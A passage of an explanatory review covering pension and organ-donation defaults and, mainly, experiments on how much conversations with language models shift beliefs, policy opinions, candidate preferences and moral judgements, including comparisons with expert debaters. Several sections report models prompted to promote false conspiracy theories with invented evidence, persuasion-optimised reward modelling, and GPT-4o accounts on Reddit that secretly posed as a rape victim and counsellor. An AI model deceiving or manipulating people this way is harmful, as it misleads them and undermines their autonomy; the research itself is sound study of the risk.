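Part of the difference arises because employees hired under the old rules raised their contributions without any nudge. Many of those hired under the new rules refused the yearly increases. In a wider sample of 21 plans, only 43 percent accepted the first one. Others left before they could keep all of their employer's contributions, and people who left cashed out 42 percent of the money in their accounts. Choi and colleagues say a sample larger than their nine firms could give a substantially different figure. But they cite records covering more than 2 million savers in which 40 percent of departing workers cashed out everything, so the losses also occur at other firms.

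A default can have a large effect even when most people reject it. In 2013 Germany began to enrol people starting "mini-jobs", very low-paid jobs, in the public pension system unless they signed a one-page form. Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter (2026), in *Opt-in or Opt-out?*, found that most opted out at once, but enrolment in the first month of a job still rose by 23 percentage points from a base of about 6 percent, and was still 16 points higher after a year in the job. The effect was almost twice as large among workers who were wrong about whether they were enrolled. About half of those enrolled after the reform were short of cash, and some of them may have been better off outside the scheme.

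### From consenting to donating

Organ donation is the most famous case of a strong default, and Simmons and colleagues cite it as an obvious one. In *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024) recount the 2003 comparison that made it famous. In seven European countries with an opt-out system, an average of 98 percent of people counted as consenting, compared with about 15 percent in four opt-in countries. In an opt-out country, though, consent means only that a person has not objected. Doctors may still need the family's permission, and hospitals need surgeons and a system for coordinating transplants.

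Dallacker and colleagues tracked the number of deceased donors in Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales, which had all switched to opt-out. The odds of donation were already rising by about 2.7 percent a year, and the switch added nothing detectable to that trend.

*Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) compared six places that switched to opt-out organ donation with 18 countries that kept opt-in. The number of deceased donors rose by 7 percent, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of about 4 percent to a rise of about 18 percent. The number of living donors, who typically give a kidney, fell by a statistically significant 29 percent. Surveys and experiments by the same team suggest this happened because people were less willing to donate while alive if they believed the opt-out system had already met the need for organs.

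In an earlier and more favourable review, *Does changing defaults save lives?*, Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2020) concluded that consent, donation and transplantation are all higher under opt-out systems, though they treat the default as one factor among many. Dallacker and colleagues object that the earlier studies tracking countries over time did not allow for trends that began before the switch to opt-out. Their objection is a good one, and a large rise in deceased donors now looks unlikely, but the newer studies do not rule out a modest one.

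The general claim that nudges are mild is therefore false. A typical letter or email from a nudge unit changes what one or two people in a hundred do, while automatic enrolment in a pension has enrolled an extra quarter of employees or more within a year in most of the settings studied. A default's strength also depends on the outcome measured, since the same pension default can greatly change who is enrolled but add only 0.6 percent of income to what they save. Anyone who argues that nudges have weak effects therefore has to specify which nudges and which effects they mean.

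## How far do conversations with language models change beliefs?

In the main experiments, a single conversation moved people's ratings by about 4 to about 25 points on a 100-point scale. The smallest shift was among American voters choosing between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, and the largest was among people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

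Many psychologists thought that evidence could hardly shift belief in conspiracy theories, because the theories satisfy needs such as certainty or a sense of control. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected instead that earlier rebuttals had failed because they were generic. Believers often know a lot about their theory, and two people may believe the same one for different reasons. A language model can respond to each person's reasons.

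Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed the theory into a short statement, which each participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers excluded anyone whose rating was below 50. In the first experiment, they randomly assigned 60 percent of the remaining participants to discuss their theory with the model. They gave the model each participant's reasons and rating and instructed it to argue the participant out of the belief. The discussion had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. The control group talked with the model about a neutral topic. Participants in both groups knew they were talking to an AI.

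Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the persuaded group than in the control group (d = 1.15). About 27 percent of the persuaded group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group. In the first experiment, people had rated a list of well-known conspiracy theories before naming their own, which might have inflated how many they claimed to believe. The second experiment dropped the list. It also disabled copying and pasting, so that participants could not paste in answers written by a chatbot. The effect was 12.3 points (d = 0.79) in that experiment and 11.0 points in a further test on a panel of less attentive survey-takers.

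These figures come from the original article, which contained errors. In 2026 the journal *Science* published an expression of concern. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* says that the screening rules in the article did not match those in the published analysis, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. That September, the researchers released a corrected dataset, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190. In the corrected data, the conversations still reduced belief by about 20 percent of its initial level. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

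Later experiments changed the set-up and still found an effect. *Just the facts* compared eight versions of the dialogue in 1,297 participants, and the effect remained after most of the changes. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that belief fell even when participants thought the AI was a human, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on people trusting a machine. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, extended the result to theories closely tied to prejudice.

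### Talking people into them

In all these experiments, the model argued against a theory that was probably false. If it succeeded because true claims are easier to support, a model arguing for the theory should do worse. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with a model randomly assigned to argue against it ("debunking") or for it ("bunking"). An automated fact-check classified 91 percent of the theories as false.

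The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. Belief averaged 55 at the start. It rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference between these two changes could be due to chance. The ordinary GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9, so its safeguards made little difference. One participant was 49 percent confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Talking to the ordinary version raised this to 99 percent, and a second conversation, in which the model corrected the false claims from the first, lowered it to 10 percent.

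Costello and colleagues had no control group in these experiments, so the figures are before-and-after changes. They justify this by noting that beliefs barely changed in the control groups of earlier studies. In the two 2024 experiments, for example, belief in the control groups fell by only 1 and 3 percent of its initial level. People were also randomly assigned, so anything else that shifts their ratings should affect both groups alike. The gap of nearly 26 points between the groups is therefore a sound estimate of the difference between hearing one side and hearing the other. The lack of a control group only makes it less certain how much of that gap came from belief rising in one group and how much from belief falling in the other.

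The average effect was similar whether the model argued for or against the theory, but large shifts were more common when it argued against. In that case, 16 percent of participants moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent when it argued in favor. Arguments against a theory led some people to abandon it, while arguments in favor more often persuaded people that it might have some merit.

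The last experiment tested four of the most advanced models at the time, with their normal safeguards but with permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when they argued for a theory and lowered it by 17 to 25 points when they argued against it. When told to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5 percent of conversations and refused to take part in another 15.6 percent, and average belief fell by 14.0 points.

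A developer or operator can limit a model's ability to strengthen belief in a conspiracy theory without losing its ability to weaken that belief. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Belief then rose by 4.6 points when the model argued for the theory, less than before, but still fell by about as much as before, 11.0 points, when it argued against it. The model did not promote the theory in about 15 percent of the conversations where it was told to. Where it did, its effect was still 64 percent of the ordinary version's.

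Participants were more cautious about what they would say in public. In the last experiment, they wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the share of people who would post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. After hearing the case for the theory from Claude or Grok, it rose by less than 9 points, which was not statistically significant. Costello and colleagues argue that this is also evidence that participants were not just giving the answers the researchers seemed to want, because the same motive should have changed their posts.

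### Political issues

People who believe or half believe a conspiracy theory are an unusual group to study. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues tested how far 19 models shifted ordinary political opinions. The average effect was 9.4 points, rising to 15.2 among people who initially disagreed with the model's position.

About two thirds of this effect seems not to require a conversation. Some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message written by the model. Messages by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and those by GPT-4.5 by 6.9 points. Conversations with the same models moved opinion 2.9 and 3.6 points more than the messages did.

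The experiments were designed to show what makes one model more persuasive than another. One candidate was *post-training*, which is any training that shapes a model's replies after it has learned to predict text from a very large collection. Hackenburg and colleagues tried two kinds of post-training aimed specifically at persuasion:

- In supervised fine-tuning, a model learned to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.26 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.
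- In reward modelling, a second model learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how much a given reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn the main model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3 in models whose code and weights are openly available.

The gain from post-training was largest for a small open model, Llama3.1-8B. Hackenburg and colleagues report that its persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which fits their headline figure of a gain of up to 51 percent. This made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger and more expensive system. Reward modelling added only 0.6 points to commercial models, which their developers had already trained extensively. But the developers' own training also made a big difference. OpenAI's March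 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version in a direct comparison, although the two are thought to be the same size.

The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the model one of eight prompts. The plainest, which told it only to be as persuasive as it could, produced an effect of 8.3 points. A prompt to concentrate on facts and evidence produced 10.6 points, or 27 percent more. Some techniques that campaigners value did worse than the plain prompt, including moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's experiences and shares stories before arguing.

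The most persuasive prompts were those that made the model produce the most checkable claims. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.77, but with so few prompts its 95 percent interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. Across all the experimental conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. These results don't prove that the claims caused the persuasion, since a prompt that asks for evidence may also change a reply's tone or length. Some of the claims were false, and accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose.

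Model size had a smaller effect. A model trained with ten times as much computation was about 1.6 points more persuasive, and a hundredfold increase would add about 3.2 points, less than the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o. Among commercial models the relationship disappeared, probably because developers train them differently. GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 are thought to be considerably larger than GPT-4o, but both were less persuasive than its March 2025 version.

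*Personalisation*, giving the model information about the person it is talking to, added only 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods, and none added more than a point. All three used people's first ratings and their written reasons, and two also used nine facts such as age, gender and party. The small gain need not contradict the idea behind the 2024 conspiracy experiments, that a model succeeds by addressing each believer's own reasons, because a model without personal information can still respond to whatever the person types. The result doesn't show how much this ability to respond contributes.

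Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt, post-training and personalisation. To avoid overestimating it, they picked the best conditions using one part of the data and measured the effect in another. The estimated effect was 15.9 points on average and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed.

### Candidates

Preferences between candidates are harder to move than opinions on policy, at least in the United States. The main evidence comes from *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, which Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants in the experiments talked with a model that advocated for one of two candidates, chosen at random. The researchers instructed the model to be positive, respectful and factual, and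 to acknowledge participants' views. Participants knew that it would try to persuade them.

Researchers recruited 2,306 citizens for the American experiment before the 2024 election. After talking to the pro-Harris model for about six minutes, likely Trump voters had moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. They say this is roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020, which implies that an advertisement moved people by about one point. People who already supported the model's candidate became only slightly more favourable.

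In the Canadian experiment, during the 2025 federal election, models argued for the Liberal leader Mark Carney or the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre. The Polish experiment took place during that year's presidential election, with the centrist-liberal Rafał Trzaskowski and the right-wing Karol Nawrocki as the candidates. In both countries the conversations moved people by about 10 points.

In the British experiments, people who disagreed with a policy moved by 15.2 points on average, almost four times as far as the likely Trump voters. The comparison is rough because the models, conversation lengths and populations all differed. The contrast between the United States and the other two countries is more informative, because the same researchers used much the same method in all three. Americans had been hearing arguments about Trump for nine years by then, so a model's arguments may have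 included little that was new to them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less well, which fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

As with policies, information worked better than other approaches. Nature Asia reports that discussing facts and policies persuaded people more than discussing the candidates' personalities. David Rand, a senior author of both the *Nature* and the *Science* papers, likewise concludes in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that the models persuade "by providing many factual claims that support their side".

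### Moral judgement

Opinions about a policy or a candidate depend partly on facts, so new information can reasonably change them. It is less obvious that a model could change the principles people use to tell right from wrong. Lyu, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) with two versions of GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, the view that acting morally means following certain rules, even when breaking one would do more good. The other argued from utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall.

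In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two models, assigned at random, and then judged it again.

Lyu and colleagues scored the answers with a method called process dissociation, which measures the two inclinations separately. It uses two kinds of dilemma. In one kind, a harmful act produces a greater good, so utilitarians accept it and deontologists reject it. In the other kind, the harm outweighs the good, so both reject it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person rejects the harmful act in 60 percent of the dilemmas where it does more good and in 90 percent of those where it doesn't. The utilitarian score is the difference, which shows how much the consequences affect the person's answer:

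U = 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30

The deontological score is the rate at which the person rejects harm in the cases where consequences do not drive the answer:

D = 0.60 / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.86

After the discussions, people who had talked with the deontological model had higher deontological scores than the other group (d = 0.90), and people who had talked with the utilitarian model had higher utilitarian scores (d = 0.98). Each model raised the inclination it argued for and left the other roughly unchanged. Both effects are large by Cohen's standard, but with only 124 participants, the deontological effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.3.

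A more serious limitation is that participants judged the same dilemmas they had just discussed. Someone who accepted the model's verdict on most of the 20 cases would get a very different score without adopting a new moral outlook. Lyu and colleagues partly addressed this with a second experiment, in which the shifts carried over to people's views of contentious social policies.

### Why the results differ

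The results vary partly because researchers count different participants. People who already agree with the model have little room to move towards its position, so including them lowers the average. Costello, Pennycook and Rand studied only people who believed the theory that the model argued against. Their results of 12 and 17 points should therefore be compared with the 15.2 points among people who disagreed with a policy, not with the overall average of 9.4. On that basis, conversations changed conspiracy beliefs and policy opinions by similar amounts.

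People also change their beliefs less when those beliefs matter a lot to them. In the 2024 experiments, participants who called their conspiracy theory extremely important to their view of the world moved by 5.8 points, about half the average or less, although the 95 percent interval is 0.3 to 11.4. This may also help explain the small effect on Trump voters, since many Americans see their choice of president as part of who they are.

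The effect varies by topic, even within one kind of belief. Across the 2026 conspiracy experiments, the gap between people who heard the case for a theory and people who heard the case against it was 38.7 points for the claim that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job, but 18.3 points for the claim that the government is hiding something at Area 51, a secret air base in Nevada. People who trusted AI more were persuaded more easily in either direction, and people who used it often were persuaded less easily. Political views, religiosity and age made no reliable difference.

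The effect of conversation length is harder to determine. Conversations averaged about six minutes in the American election experiment, 8.4 in the 2024 conspiracy experiments and nine in the British policy experiments. The effect on people who disagreed was no larger in the British experiments than in the strongest conspiracy experiment, even though a longer conversation leaves room for more claims, which should help the persuader. Comparing short and long chats within the British data doesn't settle the question either, because participants could leave after two turns, and those who stayed for ten may have been more open to persuasion from the start.

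The choice of comparison group can change a result more than any of this. If the comparison group hears the opposite case instead of discussing a neutral topic, its beliefs shift the other way, so the gap between the groups combines two effects. This is why the same 2026 experiment can produce either a rise of 13.6 points or a gap of nearly 26.

The measured effect also depends on how the question is worded. Costello, Pennycook and Rand measured belief mainly with a summary of what each participant had written, and the effect on this measure was 16.8 points in the whole sample. For 303 people whose theory closely matched one on a standard questionnaire, they could also use the questionnaire's wording, and the effect on that measure was 12.0 points.

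Using Cohen's d doesn't remove these differences, and it can add another. The 13.6-point rise in the 2026 experiments is about 1.2 standard deviations, but only because everyone started out unsure, so the first ratings had a standard deviation of only about 11 points.

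## Are language models more persuasive than people?

In typed conversations with strangers, the strongest language models are now more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. The experiments in the previous section could not show this because they did not compare the models with human persuaders. A 12-point shift would be less remarkable if a well-prepared person could also produce it.

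Until recently, the evidence suggested that language models and people were about equally persuasive. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies that compared the two directly, with a total of 17,422 participants. The average difference was g = 0.02 in the models' favour (95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). Hedges' g is Cohen's d with a correction for small samples. Huang and Wang (2023), in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, had found a similar result across 121 experiments, but these covered many kinds of AI communicators, including virtual assistants and robot journalists.

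### Why the tie dated quickly

Hölbling and colleagues searched for studies until 22 May 2025, and the newest model in the studies they collected was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Five of their 12 estimates come from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, the generations before GPT-4. Seven come from single written messages, which were less persuasive than conversations with the same model in the 2025 political experiments. The live human persuaders were ordinary survey participants. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, one of the pooled studies, found the models' messages about as persuasive as those written by laypeople, and the researchers thought experts might do better.

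The 12 estimates also varied widely, and sampling error explains only about a quarter of the variation. Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the rest by model, format and topic. In a regression that included all three, conversations had an advantage of about half a standard deviation over single messages.

But 12 estimates cannot separate these influences. All five GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 estimates come from single messages, and all three Claude estimates come from conversations. GPT-4 was tested in both formats, but its single messages were about health and its conversations were about politics. The regression also implies that the two oldest models were more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. Hölbling and colleagues warn that the regression may be fitting noise.

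### Debates and quizzes

Two of the pooled studies compared a model with a live person. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, ran ten-minute online debates with 900 Americans on topics such as school uniforms. They randomly assigned each participant a topic, a side to argue and an opponent, either GPT-4 or another participant. In half the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

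GPT-4 with these facts did best. The odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2 percent higher than after a debate with a person who lacked the facts (95 percent interval 26 to 161 percent). Suppose, as an invented example, that 30 percent of people agree with their opponent after debating a human. Odds 81.2 percent higher would raise that to about 44 percent. Salvi and colleagues also put the result another way. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent 64.4 percent of the time, which follows from the same odds ratio:

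1.812 / (1 + 1.812) ≈ 0.644

Without the facts, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9 percent, but the interval runs from −16 to 77 percent, so it may have had no advantage. Having the facts did not detectably help human opponents.

Salvi and colleagues reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal data than without it. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged in *Author Correction* (2026) that this result came from a calculation error. The corrected p-value is 0.07, so the experiment doesn't establish that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive. The corrected result is closer to those of the 2025 political experiments, in which personalisation added less than half a point.

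Debating is a hard way to persuade someone, because the other person argues back throughout. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, participants on average moved towards the side they had been told to defend.

The human debaters also had no financial reason to win. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid their human persuaders for success. In the main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. The others chatted about each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of 354 human persuaders, who had instructions to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others.

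When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 59.9 percent when a human did. Claude's lead was 3.5 percentage points for right answers, perhaps because people mostly accepted those from anyone, and 10.3 points for wrong answers. People who worked alone got 70.2 percent of the questions right, compared with 62.4 percent for those a human tried to mislead and 55.1 percent for those Claude tried to mislead.

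Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about a point with each question, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth. Nearly all of the decline came from questions where it argued for the wrong answer. When quiz takers stayed at least 80 percent sure of the right answer despite Claude's arguments against it, they followed Claude less often afterward (60.5 percent of the time, down from 72.6 percent). Human persuaders did not lose trust this way. A single conversation may therefore overstate the advantage of a model that people use repeatedly and sometimes catch arguing for a wrong answer.

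The result also depended on the model. In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive overall than the human persuaders from the main experiment, although it was better at misleading people.

### Campaign advertisements

Nearly half of the participants in Hölbling and colleagues' analysis came from a 2025 study that compared chatbots with campaign messages and found no significant difference in persuasiveness. Three of that study's researchers, Chen, Kalla and Le, then tested newer models. Their paper, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), reports two survey experiments with 19,145 participants.

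Some participants in the first experiment considered whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local residents. They watched an unrelated video, watched a 30- to 60-second video of a person arguing in favour, or chatted with one of four models that argued in favour. The human video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the models raised it by 20.3 percentage points on average.

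The two experiments directly tested only one human persuader, the video on immigration. On the other issue, the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the human video with a blank page. Chen and colleagues instead adjusted an estimate from the 2025 study for differences between the samples, which gave 5.9 points for the video and 13.6 for the models. The second experiment tested newer models and had no human condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised agreement with its side by 18.7 points and Grok 4 by 11.8. This 6.9-point gap is as large as the gap between the average model and the human video on immigration.

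In the typical chat, the model wrote about 600 words over seven turns, which is much more persuasion than a short video contains. Comparing the two can help a campaign decide what to spend money on, but a person given seven turns might also have been more persuasive than the video.

Chen and colleagues also gave half the chatbots the information-based instructions that had worked best in the 2025 British experiments. On average, the instructions made no difference. They appeared to help Claude a little, but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 points. How models rank against people therefore depends partly on how well the instructions suit each model.

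### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

A fairer test has people argue in the same kind of conversation as the model, and the most demanding tests also use people who are good at arguing. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, in 100 formal debates against 20 experienced debaters. Five raters judged each debate without knowing who had taken part. The model won 51.2 percent of its debates and ranked sixth of the 21 contestants on average score. So a model of that generation was about level with skilled debaters, at least according to judges.

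Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and measured changes in opinion instead of judges' scores. Each persuadee rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the position again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI.

Four groups of people competed with the models:

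- The random laypeople were 132 survey workers, who could earn a £10 bonus by finishing in the top tenth.
- The tournament winners were 87 survey workers, roughly the top tenth of 1,154 who had competed to persuade strangers over four rounds.
- The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten issues themselves and did about eight hours of paid research.
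- The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week in advance.

The best performers in the last three groups won prizes of up to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, which depended on how persuasive they were relative to the AI. The AI still beat every group, by these margins on the 100-point scale:

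| Persuaders | Their effect on opinion | AI's lead over them | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |

The AI moved opinion by about 12.9 points, and the debaters achieved roughly two thirds of that. Skill clearly matters, since the debaters moved opinion nearly twice as far as random laypeople did. The canvassers did no better than the tournament winners despite their experience, perhaps because much of what they learned going door to door doesn't carry over to online chat.

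The AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was largest among people who initially opposed the position. Of these, 48 percent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with a person, depending on the group. The same researchers also found that the AI raised more money for charity than canvassers did, and that its lead on attitudes was much smaller months later.

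A group average could hide a few exceptionally persuasive people, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect for every layperson and debater, counting debaters twice if they returned for a second experiment. The highest of the 318 estimates was 4.0 points below the AI's. Most people held too few conversations for a reliable individual score, so the researchers adjusted each estimate towards the average for that person's group. Without that adjustment, three scores were significantly above the AI's, but chance alone would have produced about 16 if everyone had been exactly as persuasive as the AI.

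### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

Chess players improved by studying the programs that beat them, and debaters might improve the same way. Hackenburg and colleagues invited the debaters back, and 43 came. Over two four-hour sessions, they used a tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see how far each of their past conversations had shifted opinion. It also showed them what the AI would have written in their place at any point in those conversations.

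After coaching, the debaters wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but they became only 1.0 point more persuasive, which could be due to chance. They had trailed the AI in the same experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and trailed it by 4.1 afterward. Their own improvement accounts for only about half of that change, and the rest seems to be because the AI was slightly less persuasive the second time. (The 4.6 in the table compares the debaters with the AI's average across three experiments.)

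Limiting the AI's speed and reply length reduced its advantage much more than coaching the debaters did. Before coaching, debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. In the coaching experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues also randomly assigned some persuadees to an AI limited to roughly the debaters' pace and reply length. The difference in persuasiveness between this AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points (95 percent interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the restricted one.

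This is good evidence that the lead comes from how much the AI can write in the time available, and it fits the researchers' finding that conversations with more factual claims persuade more. Because they restricted length and speed together, the experiment can't show which matters. The restriction also didn't fully match the AI's output to the debaters'. The restricted AI's conversations averaged 6.4 turns and the coached debaters' averaged 4.7, so the AI probably still wrote about a quarter more words in total. If so, it was no more persuasive per word than the debaters.

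Salvi and colleagues ran debates that partly fit this explanation. They limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage, so it wrote less than the human debaters, and it clearly beat them only when it had personal data. This suggests that volume isn't the only possible source of an advantage.

Outside an experiment, people who use AI to persuade have no reason to slow it down, so they keep the advantage its speed gives them. But the experiments may exaggerate that advantage, because the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. A canvasser who could use prepared text might narrow the gap.

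### What "superhuman persuasion" means here

In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. These experiments support the phrase in the sense that AI shifted strangers' opinions further than skilled people did in a quarter of an hour of typing. The phrase would be misleading if it implied that people can't resist, since just over half of those who initially opposed a position still did not support it after talking with the AI.

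"More persuasive than people" can also mean better than the best people at every kind of persuasion. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, separates four levels: the median person, the median professional, the best people, and performance meaningfully beyond theirs. Linch counts diplomacy, relationship-building and mass persuasion as well as argument, and places current AI between the median person and the median professional. This judgement rests more on AI's apparent lack of influence in the world than on experiments. The test against champion debaters doesn't refute it, because nobody has yet run the same test against leading politicians, negotiators or salespeople.

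All the direct comparisons between models and people described here used text. In speech, a person's voice, standing and warmth might count for more. *Researchers used AI phone calls* (Dolan, 2026) describes a telephone trial with 4,300 American adults, in which it made no meaningful difference to persuasion whether the AI caller sounded male or female. This result compares AI voices with each other, so it doesn't show how a human caller would have done. Hackenburg and colleagues mention earlier studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, which gives some reason to doubt that speech would reverse the result of the text comparisons.

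The persuaders in these experiments were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, so they lacked the trust that a doctor or an old friend starts with. Someone who has that trust may need far fewer words to persuade.

Finally, the people being persuaded were volunteers paid about £12 an hour. In an experiment without paid volunteers, according to Linch, researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it, and the accounts outperformed about 98 percent of human users. But some accounts posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor, so the result reflects lies about identity as well as argument. The forum's users had also asked to hear opposing views.

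Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. The 2026 American midterm elections gave this view some support. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a campaign that used chatbots to text voters and got replies from 1.7 percent of them. Even if everyone who replied had moved by the 12.9 points seen in the British experiments, the average shift among all the voters texted would have been about 0.2 points.

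## Do the changes last, and do people act on them?

Most of the shift in political opinion that follows a persuasive conversation fades within months. Changes in belief about conspiracy theories have lasted better over the two months that researchers have checked. People also act on what a model tells them when acting is easy, for example by signing a petition. But the instructions that make a model best at changing opinions don't produce the most signatures.

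### Follow-ups from two weeks to ten months

To measure how well the effect lasts, researchers later ask the same participants the same questions and compare the persuaded group with the control group again. They divide the later effect by the immediate effect to find the share that remains.

Two small studies found no fading after two weeks, though they could easily have missed it. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports a 400-person experiment on intellectual humility, roughly the willingness to accept that one may be wrong. The AI dialogue raised scores by 0.187 points compared with the control group, and the difference was the same 14 days later. But the 95 percent interval for the change over those 14 days runs from about −0.09 to 0.09 points, so half the effect could have disappeared. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting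 changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that people's moral judgements were still shifted in the chatbot's direction after two weeks, but it had only about 50 participants and the two-week result was barely significant (p = 0.043).

Follow-ups after a month or more are more informative:

| Time since the conversation | Subject | Persuader | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | British policy issues | AI | 36% and 42% |
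| 1 month | Trump or Harris | AI | about a third |
| 2 months | A conspiracy theory the person believed | AI | no detectable loss |
| 5 to 10 months | British policy issues | AI | 14% |
| 5 to 10 months | British policy issues | People | 5%, indistinguishable from none |

Both one-month figures for policy issues come from conversations with GPT-4o in the first of the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The lower figure covers ten selected issues, and the higher one covers a much wider set.

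The figure for Trump and Harris comes from the election experiments by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on those experiments, reports that a conversation raised support for a candidate by 2 to 3 points on average, and that roughly a third of the increase remained a month later. The effect after a month was therefore about one point on a 100-point scale.

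Costello and colleagues recontacted the participants in the first of their 2024 conspiracy experiments after ten days and again after two months. At both dates, average belief was within a point of its level just after the experiment. The interval for the change at two months runs from −2.2 to 2.3 points, so most of the original 16.8-point effect must have survived. These figures predate the 2026 correction, but in the description published with the corrected data, Costello and colleagues still report that the effect remained after two months.

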